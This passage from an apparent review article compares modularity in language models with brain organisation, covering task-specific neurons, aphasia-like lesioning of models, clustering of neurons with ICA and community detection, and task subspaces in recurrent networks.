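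The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends more on the important ones. Two circuits that share few connections may therefore still partly perform each other's tasks, which is why Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity. But the median is 0.11, so one formal task's circuit typically recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another, far less than a shared language module would.

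### Four domains in larger models

Han and colleagues used larger models and divided reasoning into three domains. Their 46 tasks comprised 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. One physical pair contrasts a rubber duck dropped in a bath with an iron chain dropped in a pool. In one social pair, the model must say how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The team tested a model on a task only if it got both versions right at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

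For each task, they ranked the MLP neurons by attribution and kept the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. On average, two tasks shared 12.9% of their combined neurons if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Overlap was higher within domains in all six models. A clustering algorithm that was not given the domains largely recovered them, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance).

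The team then ran counterfactual ablations, in which they disabled the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. They repeated this for all 2,070 combinations. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss, same domain | Accuracy loss, other domains |
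|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Disabling the language neurons lowered performance in the other domains by less than half a point, and disabling the other domains' neurons lowered language performance by about 0.4 points. The evidence for a social module is the weakest, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

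The 25.9-point average also gives most weight to formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain combinations. Some formal reasoning tasks are close variants, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

Accuracy loss depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues compared all three kinds in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the loss in percentage points, first for tasks in the same domain and then for tasks in other domains.

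| Neurons disabled | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three kinds of ablation lowered performance more within the domain than outside it. But removing the information lowered it by at most 8.5 points, so most of the large losses came from giving the neurons misleading values. The model usually still works without the top 0.1% of neurons, so they are less like a brain region whose loss abolishes an ability.

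Disabling more neurons does more damage but is less selective. Disabling the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B produced a counterfactual loss of 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 across domains. Across the six models, overlap at this threshold was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. The separation is therefore strongest among the most important neurons.

The team also set the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time to zero and asked the model about a rubber band left in a hot car. Without those language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without those physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it illustrates a double dissociation.

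### Could the domains come from the wording of the tasks?

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so models might use the same neurons for them without doing the same kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first repeated the analysis with the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% to 9% of the time on reasoning tasks, mostly because it ranked the same answer higher for both. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but little grouping remained when the language tasks were excluded. The method therefore doesn't produce the three reasoning domains in every model. However, GPT-2 is a limited control because it largely failed to register the detail that changed between the two versions. A model that registers the change but can't do the reasoning would be a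 better control.

The second test clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Clusters based on SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors representing their meaning, matched the four domains best, but with an index of only 0.39. Shared vocabulary gave 0.12, and Qwen2.5-32B's starting vectors for the tokens gave 0.04. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This excess was much smaller with SBERT than with the other measures, so similar meaning probably explains part of the overlap but not all.

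Models may well separate these four groups of tasks, but it is still a hypothesis that the human brain would group all of them in the same way. Brain scans support assigning mathematics, logic and code to the multiple demand network. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner, and that they based some assignments on a general description of what a network does. For example, they assigned judgments about whether an action is moral or socially appropriate to the theory of mind network. None of the social tasks is the classic false-belief test.

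### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The two sets of results are fairly close on language tasks. Two language tasks shared about 10% of their neurons in Han and colleagues' models, and two formal tasks shared about 15% of their connections in Hanna and colleagues'. These figures are not strictly comparable, but neither suggests that one set of parts handles all of language. The results differ mainly in the overlap between language and other abilities, which was 1% in Han and colleagues' models and about 11% in Hanna and colleagues'.

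The choice of parts probably explains some of this. Hanna and colleagues kept enough connections to reproduce nearly all of a model's performance, including parts that any task might need. Han and colleagues kept only the few neurons with the strongest effects, and their results became less modular when they kept more neurons. Their language tasks also included several versions of one task, matching "this" or "these" to a noun, which would raise the overlap within language.

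The models also differed, as Han and colleagues' were larger and had been through post-training. They also note that "functional" combines several kinds of reasoning that are separate in the brain. This could explain why the functional tasks had little in common, but not why the formal tasks also had little in common. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others constant, so it is unclear which matters most.

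### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language abilities caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammatical words but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damaging different parts of a model produced these two patterns, that would be a double dissociation within language, and researchers could compare the model's errors with those of human patients.

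In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on transcripts from people with each type of aphasia. They then identified the parts most involved in that training and disabled the top 2% of them in the original models. Scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test fell further than after random damage of the same size. Asked "How are you today?", one model with Broca-linked damage answered only "Yes". But in the standard transformer, the two kinds of damage lowered the overall score by similar amounts, and an overall score can't show which abilities failed.

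Roll and colleagues compared symptoms in more detail. In five models with about 1 billion parameters, they zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. They then gave the damaged models 20 prompts from an aphasia test designed for text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the symptoms in 112,426 outputs, as well as in 5,000 texts from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

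Every symptom studied appeared in the model outputs, but at very different rates than in the human texts. Meaning was unclear in 45% of the human texts and 14% of the model outputs. Word-finding failures appeared in 22% and 0.3% respectively, and repetition loops in 11% and 43%. In a sample that speech-language pathologists had annotated, the symptoms together fitted a classical syndrome in 50 of 306 human texts but in none of 255 model outputs.

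The models always produced the most likely next token, which encourages loops, so that setting may explain some of the difference. Small models are also easier to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a single component from one layer produced no detectable symptoms.

Damage to attention and damage to MLPs had reliably different effects. MLP damage made the text vaguer and more likely to drift off topic, while attention damage affected fluency more. The differences were only a few percentage points, and both kinds of damage caused the same symptoms to different degrees, so this is not a double dissociation.

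Fridriksson and colleagues instead tried to link a model's errors to places in the brain. They used LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text, and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. The model then did two tests that stroke patients had also taken, naming pictures and completing sentences. The procedure had three steps:

1. Using data from 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentences, they fitted regressions that predicted damage in 24 brain regions from the proportions of each kind of error. The best explained about a quarter of the variation in a region.
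2. They put the damaged model's error proportions into these regressions to get a "predicted lesion".
3. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the average lesions of random groups of five.

For naming, the similar patients matched better than the random ones in 67% of 1,987 versions of the damage. For sentences, they matched better in 68% of 2,228 versions. Chance would give 50% in both cases. The correlation rose only slightly, by an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

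This is weak evidence about how the model is organised. The researchers used the model's errors both to compute the predicted lesion and to choose the patients. If errors predict brain damage in people, made-up error proportions that resembled a real patient's would tend to pass the same test. Semantic and sound-based errors predicted damage to different brain pathways, but Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may come from the human data. Two of them have ownership interests in companies with related patents.

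A follow-up by the same group, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (Yang, Newman-Norlund et al., 2026), is more informative because it tests whether patients and the model fail on the same pictures. It compared 88 patients and a damaged LLaVA on 175 pictures. LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, so the researchers predicted that semantic errors ("dog" for "cat") would occur on the same pictures in patients and the model, but that similar-sounding errors ("mat" for "cat") would not.

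The results matched the predictions. Six of eight response categories correlated between people and models across pictures (0.32 to 0.50), while similar-sounding words (0.11) and unrecognisable non-words (0.08) did not. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for one of the six, non-words that resemble the target (such as "sheeb" for "sheep"), which are also errors of sound. Some pictures may be harder for everyone, which would produce correlations even if people and models name pictures in different ways.

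A damaged model can also resemble a person with aphasia on one task but not on another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested 18 sets of attention heads whose removal was meant to make a model's answers look aphasic. Only one set, when removed by itself, had this effect both when the model told the story of Cinderella and when it explained how to make a sandwich. Damaged models can therefore produce errors that look like aphasia, but this does not show that their language abilities are divided as they are in the brain.

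### Why modules might form

If saving energy doesn't explain specialisation in models, reducing interference might, as Han and colleagues propose. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to work out a motive, and physics to judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could corrupt each other. During training, an update that improves arithmetic might also damage social reasoning if both used the same neurons. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

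The explanation is plausible, and Han and colleagues cite a similar case, a vision network that developed separate parts for faces and objects when trained on both. But their experiments examined only trained models, so they did not test whether interference caused the separation. Researchers could test this by training models on mixtures of tasks that interfere to different degrees and checking whether more interference produces more separate neurons.

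Researchers can also design a model with separate functions. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, a 2026 paper by AlKhamissi and colleagues, describes a model whose experts have brain-like specialisations. According to Han and colleagues, this design preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. The result suggests that separating functions need not make a model worse, but it can't show that modules arise on their own, because the designers chose them. Evidence that separation improves performance would support the interference theory more strongly.

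Wang and colleagues' second model also had experts, but its designers had not assigned them functions. Damage linked to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia had more distinct effects in this model than in the standard transformer. However, the model sends each token to only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, and Wang and colleagues note that this routing may make damage look more local than the underlying functions are.

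## Grouping units by shared activity without choosing tasks first

Localizers and circuit experiments start from tasks that researchers chose, so they can only find modules for those tasks. Neuroscientists also have methods that need no tasks. They record activity, group the parts whose activity rises and falls together, and then ask what each group does. Researchers have applied these methods to language models, where it is easy to find groups but harder to show that they are functional modules.

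### Networks in the resting brain

When someone lies in a scanner without a task, the fMRI signal still rises and falls slowly, and the signals from some brain regions rise and fall together. Neuroscientists call this correlation functional connectivity. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* gives one proposed explanation, that regions people repeatedly use together stay correlated even at rest.

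*Homological landscape of human brain functional sub-circuits* uses a standard atlas that groups the cortex into seven such networks: visual, somatomotor, dorsal attention, ventral attention, limbic, frontoparietal and default mode. *Visual stimulation by extensive visual media consumption can be beneficial*, a study of motor learning, uses a finer version that splits the seven into 17. *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* applied a different algorithm to scans of 843 people and found 12. The networks can be quite reproducible. For example, *An integrated resource for functional and structural connectivity of the marmoset brain* found similar networks in two separate marmoset datasets. But the number of networks depends on the method and on how much detail the researcher wants.

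Functional connectivity is only a correlation. Two regions may be active together because one drives the other, or because a third drives both.

A language model has no resting state because it computes only when it has text to process. Researchers therefore run it on ordinary text and treat each token, or each whole text, like one time point in a brain scan.

### Two ways to find groups

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each unit's activity is a weighted sum of a few hidden signals. In matrix form, X = AS, where X is the recorded activity, S holds the hidden signals, and A holds each unit's weight for each signal. The units with large weights for one signal form a network.

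Only X is known, so ICA needs a criterion for choosing among the many possible solutions. The distribution of a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than those of the individual signals. ICA therefore looks for combinations of units whose combined activity is as far from a bell curve as possible. FastICA, a common version, first rescales the activity to remove correlations and equalise variance. For each combination w, it then computes the average of G(w·z), where z is the rescaled activity and G is a function such as log cosh. It adjusts w to move this average as far as possible from the value a bell curve would give.

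Community detection starts from a graph, in which the nodes are parts of the model and the links join parts that are related in some way. The Louvain algorithm looks for the grouping with the highest modularity:

modularity = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the graph, L is the number inside the group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's members. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if the same nodes were linked at random.

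Suppose six units follow two hidden signals, a and b, which vary independently and by the same amount. We link any two units whose correlation is above 0.5.

| Unit | Activity | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2a | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2a + b | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | a + 2b | 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 2b | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 2b | 4, 5 |

Units 1 and 3 correlate at 0.89, units 3 and 4 at 0.80, units 1 and 4 at 0.45, and units 1 and 5 not at all. The six units have seven links between them. The grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} has three links and seven link ends in each group, so its modularity is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36. Moving unit 3 to the other group lowers this to 0.12, and putting all six units in one group lowers it to 0.

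Given enough data, ICA would recover the weights in the middle column, apart from their overall scale and sign. If we count a unit as part of a network when its weight is above 1.5, we get the same two groups. With a cut-off of 0.5, units 3 and 4 belong to both networks. Community detection of this kind can't find such overlaps, because it puts every unit in exactly one group.

Some algorithms let the researcher set the scale directly. The constant Potts model scores a grouping by the number of links inside groups minus γ times the number of pairs inside groups. In the example, the two-group split scores highest when γ is between 1/9 and 1. A single group of six scores higher below 1/9, and every unit ends up alone above 1.

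### Networks of units found with ICA

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Each coordinate of every MLP layer's output was a node, which gives 9,216 nodes in GPT-2. The input texts were news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from one set of texts, then ran ICA separately on each of 100 other texts and counted how often a similar network reappeared. Two networks counted as similar if the units they shared made up more than 20% of their combined units. In GPT-2, most templates reappeared often. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template reappeared at least 55 times for every kind of text, while another reappeared 64 times for code and never for anything else. ChatGLM3-6B produced only 19 matches in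 total. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. That may be right, but unstable networks in the larger model would produce the same numbers.

They then ablated the networks. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy after fine-tuning on each task, in per cent.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% of units removed | Ten networks removed (under 2% of units) |
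|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Acceptability of sentences (CoLA) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |

The effect of removing a single network varied greatly. On news topics, removing one network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57%, while removing another of 37 units left it at 85%. In the opposite experiment, the team kept only the units in the networks and removed the rest. With 512 networks, GPT-2 kept its full accuracy on film reviews using 1,357 units, about 15% of the total.

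These units clearly matter, but it is less clear that they serve any particular function. Qwen2.5-3B fell to 0% on five of seven tests after the team removed its ten networks. Guessing would score well above zero on such tests, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. When the team asked ChatGLM3-6B to summarise a news story with one network removed, it kept repeating "12,000,000". This looks like general breakdown, which could come from removing the outlier units that Hanna and colleagues warned about. The random control doesn't rule that out.

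The overlap between networks supports the same conclusion. The ten GPT-2 networks for news had between 15 and 72 units each, or 366 in all counting repeats, but figures from the experiment that kept networks imply that only 86 of these were different units. The average unit would then belong to about four of the ten networks. Disabling any of several networks may therefore do damage because they contain the same few important units.

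The networks seem to reflect something set during a model's training. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) split two models' activity into 64 networks each and compared how the networks' average activity changed from token to token. The best-matching pair in LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version correlated at 0.95, while models trained independently did not align. The paper proposes using this as a fingerprint to detect copied models. A related method, in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), uses ICA to choose which neurons to keep when shrinking a model, and like the fingerprint, it doesn't require knowing what a network does.

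### Weight matrices that matter for the same skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped much larger parts. Their nodes were whole weight matrices, seven per layer, in three versions of Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters. They linked matrices through shared skills instead of correlated activity:

1. They took 53 skills from cognitive science, such as working memory, planning and empathy. GPT-3.5 then read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and picked the skills each question required.
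2. For each dataset, they pruned the model, deleting the weights that mattered least for its questions. A matrix counted as important if most of its weights survived, with less credit if pruning changed the model's accuracy.
3. They connected a matrix strongly to a skill if it was important for the datasets that often required that skill. Two matrices had a strong link if they were connected to the same skills.
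4. They ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times, because its result varies from run to run, and grouped the matrices that often landed together.

They also grouped the skills by the matrices each skill relied on, and compared the result with four human categories: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08, so the match was no better than chance. The groups of matrices did differ in their mix of skills.

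Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned one group of matrices at a time on datasets that matched its skills, but did not ablate the groups. Accuracy was about the same as when they fine-tuned a similar random set of matrices, and fine-tuning every matrix worked best. They conclude that skills are widely distributed and compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on one another.

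The experiment is too coarse to support much of that. Each matrix holds at least 16 million weights, so the experiment would miss a module of a few thousand scattered neurons. The skill labels are also doubtful. They include time management and echoic memory (the brief memory of sounds), and it is hard to see how GPT-3.5 could tell whether a written question needs them. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn, which may not be where it does the computation.

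### Neurons and texts sorted together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons and texts at the same time, pairing each group of neurons with the texts on which it was most active. They used the hidden neurons of every MLP layer in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They drew the 8,400 texts equally from seven categories (coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing) but did not give the algorithm these labels.

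For each neuron and text, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over all tokens, then standardised the result for each neuron. The algorithm maximises the product of two quantities:

- activation modularity, the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module
- balance, K / Σ(1 / nₖsₖ), where K is the number of modules and module k has nₖ neurons and sₖ texts

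Without the balance term, the best solution might be one huge module and several tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that raises the product most, does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text moves.

With ten modules in the 7B model, neurons' activity on their own module's texts averaged 0.70 standard deviations above their usual level. This figure may overstate how specialised the neurons are, because the algorithm selects for this difference and even noise would produce some of it. Yu and colleagues compared their method with other clustering algorithms, but not with shuffled data.

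A better test used 1,400 texts that were not used to form the modules. A simple classifier identified a text's category 75% of the time from its average activity in each of the ten modules, compared with about 14% for guessing. With groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, the classifier was right 71% of the time. The modules therefore carry a good deal of information about the kind of text, though most of it doesn't depend on the new method. The team ran no ablations, so the results don't show that the model needs a module to process the kind of text associated with it.

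### Do the groups match human categories?

| Study | Parts grouped | Match with human categories | Overlap between groups | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Coordinates of MLP outputs | Not measured; some networks recur across kinds of text | Apparently heavy | Ablation, random control |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | At chance for cognitive skills | Not allowed | Fine-tuning, random control |
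| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons and texts | Good for seven kinds of text | Not allowed | None |

The results of Bhandari's and Yu's teams conflict less than they seem to. Coding, translation and mathematics differ in vocabulary and format, so neurons that respond to those features could be active for one task and not the others. Many kinds of question involve planning and working memory, which have no vocabulary of their own.

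None of the three establishes how much modules overlap. "Decoupled" in the title of Yu and colleagues' paper refers to the algorithm's rule that each neuron belongs to one module. They adopted the rule to simplify the problem, but it would prevent the algorithm from identifying neurons that serve two functions.

The number of groups also affects what functions the groups appear to have. When Yu and colleagues raised it from 10 to 20, a programming module split into code analysis and software and system programming, and a writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions, but dividing units into more groups will usually produce narrower topics. Liu and colleagues' results were more erratic. When they kept only the units in the networks they found in Qwen2.5-3B, the model's accuracy on news topics was 12% with 10 networks, 0.6%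 with 64 and 73% with 128.

### Grouping neurons by their effects

Two neurons can be active at the same time without working together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem much better than the three earlier studies in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate its effect on the model's top prediction. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that were in the top five together far more often than chance predicts, and grouped the linked neurons using the constant Potts model.

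They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, and if the prediction did not change substantially when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They always kept a few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts.

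In a smaller run, they compared ways of choosing the neurons:

| Basis for grouping | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Neurons shuffled between groups | 2.9% |

Grouping units by activation alone did no better than shuffling. The experiment didn't use ICA or Yu and colleagues' algorithm, so it doesn't directly refute results from those methods, but it is a good reason not to treat shared activity as evidence of shared function.

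Shilov and colleagues also tested the effect of group size by trying 14 values of γ. The best single value explained 5.7% of prompts, the best six together explained 10.3%, and all 14 explained 10.4%. They got the same best six when they repeated the selection using only the original prompts. So no single scale suits every group, but pooling scales gives a fairly stable total. At any one scale, each neuron still belongs to only one group.

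The groups are far narrower than the skills in the other studies. One consists of six neurons in six layers that, after "an", favour words beginning with a vowel. Removing any one neuron makes almost no difference, because the others compensate, but removing all six makes the model continue "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". An eight-neuron group helps with addition. When a language model labelled the groups, it classed 42% as completing common phrases and only 4% as retrieval or computation. About 90% of prompts remain unexplained. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses any group whose neurons work at several positions.

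### Topic, vocabulary and computation

Even a reproducible group may reflect what a text is about instead of what the model does with it. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. Features that tended to occur in the same passages fell into two large groups, one for code and mathematics and one for English text. Yu and colleagues' five-module version has the same problem, because its groups include short queries and non-English text, which are properties of the input.

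Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used interventions to separate a topic from an operation on it. In Gemma 2 2B, they linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity correlated above 0.9 across a prompt's tokens, and discarded features that are active in many contexts. Prompts about capitals, currencies and languages gave groups such as one for China and another for capital cities. When the researchers suppressed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's capital with Nigeria's. Such swaps of country worked 96% of the time, and swaps of the question, such as from capital to language, worked 93% of the time. For verbs, where the operations included finding a synonym or the past tense, swaps of the operation worked only 23% of the time. Deng and colleagues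 chose the tasks in advance and chose the groups partly by their effects, so the study tested candidate groups more than it searched openly for them.

Han and colleagues controlled for the wording of their texts when they studied task-defined neurons, but Liu's, Bhandari's and Yu's teams did not. These three teams also did not repeat the grouping on randomised networks, which is the control that follows from the dead-salmon argument. Shilov and colleagues' tests are stronger because a group passes only if it affects the prediction. For instance, one group promotes "each" only where the phrase "each other" fits. An even stronger test would use texts that share a topic and vocabulary but need different computations, such as a story about a shop followed by either a sum or a question about what the shopkeeper believes. If the groups also separated those texts, topic could not explain the separation.

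## Modules as directions in activity space instead of single neurons

Most of the methods so far look for modules made of whole parts, such as neurons, attention heads or weight matrices. But a function could have its own direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, and share all of those neurons with other functions. Removing the neurons would damage the other functions too, so a researcher who relied on this test would miss the module.

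### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several features of a stimulus or task, such as an object's colour and its shape. This is common in real brains. UA.News' *Most mouse cortex neurons are versatile* reports that most cells recorded across 43 areas of the mouse cortex responded to several kinds of information, though cells in the primary sensory areas were more specialised. The researchers could still identify a cell's functional module from its responses with high accuracy.

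Neurons that respond to several features can combine them linearly or nonlinearly. Let a be 1 if an object is red and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if it is round and 0 if not. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds with a weighted sum, such as a + b. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity might respond with ab, which is 1 only for objects that are both red and round. *Neural population coding* explains that nonlinear mixtures let later brain areas extract more information with weighted sums. For example, no weighted sum of a and b can separate objects that are red or round but not both from all other objects. Including ab makes this possible, because a + b − 2ab is 1 for those objects and 0 for the others.

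Mixing need not be random either. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that neurons' response profiles differed significantly from what random mixing would produce in both the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose two neurons carry two signals, a for task A and b for task B:

- neuron 1 = a + b
- neuron 2 = a − b

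Later parts of the network recover a as half the sum of the two neurons' activities and b as half the difference. The table shows the recovered values when a is 3 and b is 1.

| Removed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Direction of a | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Direction of b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

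Removing either neuron disrupts both signals. Signal a lies along the direction in which both neurons rise together, and b along the direction in which neuron 1 rises while neuron 2 falls. Subtracting 3 from both neurons' activity removes a and leaves b intact. The researcher finds the double dissociation only after rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

People often take mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature, as a sign of superposition, the theory that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be mixed without superposition. For example, two neurons can each respond to the same two signals even though the signals' directions are perpendicular.

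### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back into the network at every time step, on many cognitive tasks at once. They measured how specialised each unit was for one of two tasks:

fractional task variance = (V₁ − V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the unit's activity across trials of the first and second tasks, respectively. The result is +1 if the unit varies only in the first task, −1 if it varies only in the second, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

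The result depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Units formed clusters that specialised in particular tasks when the networks used softplus, whose output is never negative. With tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, most units took part in both tasks, and Yang's team concluded that these networks lacked modular structure. In 2024, Driscoll and colleagues proposed that such networks do have functional structure that is not aligned with individual units.

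Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this proposal in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks and focused on two that need different computations. In "Anti", the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1", it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus network, 74% of the units varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

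### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues multiply the vector of activity h by a matrix Q to get new coordinates, z = Qh. They divide these coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. They try three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block consists of whole units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes but keeps them perpendicular, which is enough for the two-neuron example.
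- An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the axes. If neuron 1 were a + b and neuron 2 were just b, the two signals' directions would be 45 degrees apart, so no rotation could line up with both. But the new coordinates "neuron 1 minus neuron 2" and "neuron 2" would separate them.

For the recurrent networks, the procedure has three steps:

1. They run the network on both tasks and record its activity.
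2. They train Q together with two linear readouts. One has to produce the correct output for task A from the A block alone, and the other has to do the same for task B.
3. They run the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step they compute z, set one block to zero, convert the result back with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue.

A double dissociation index measures the outcome. It equals the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that difference is negative.

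Their second experiment uses a task from a 2013 prefrontal cortex study by Mante and colleagues, in which a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicates which to report. Intact tanh networks were right 87.2% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would score 50%, so the index would be only about 0.37 even if each removal reduced its own task to guessing and left the other unaffected.

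| Network and tasks | Units | Orthogonal | Invertible linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

For Anti and DM1 in the tanh network, a learned permutation reached only 0.08, so a better choice of units would not have helped much. These results are good evidence for Driscoll and colleagues' proposal. The 0.47 is somewhat inflated, because it is the best result across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits the team tried.

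The separation isn't complete. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the tasks also depend on activity that belongs to neither subspace.

In the same networks, a direction can carry information without mattering to the computation. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for colour. Each explained about 77% of the variation, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The effective subspaces had about 15 dimensions each.

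### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues then looked for subspaces in models that other researchers had trained. In vision models, they separated the content of a picture from its style, using photographs redrawn in the styles of paintings. They trained Q so that one block produced similar vectors for the same scene in different styles, while the other produced similar vectors for different scenes in the same style.

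The same method separated meaning from syntax in language models. It used paraphrases, which kept a sentence's meaning, and other sentences that kept only its structure. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Artists paint through brushes in their hands when creating".

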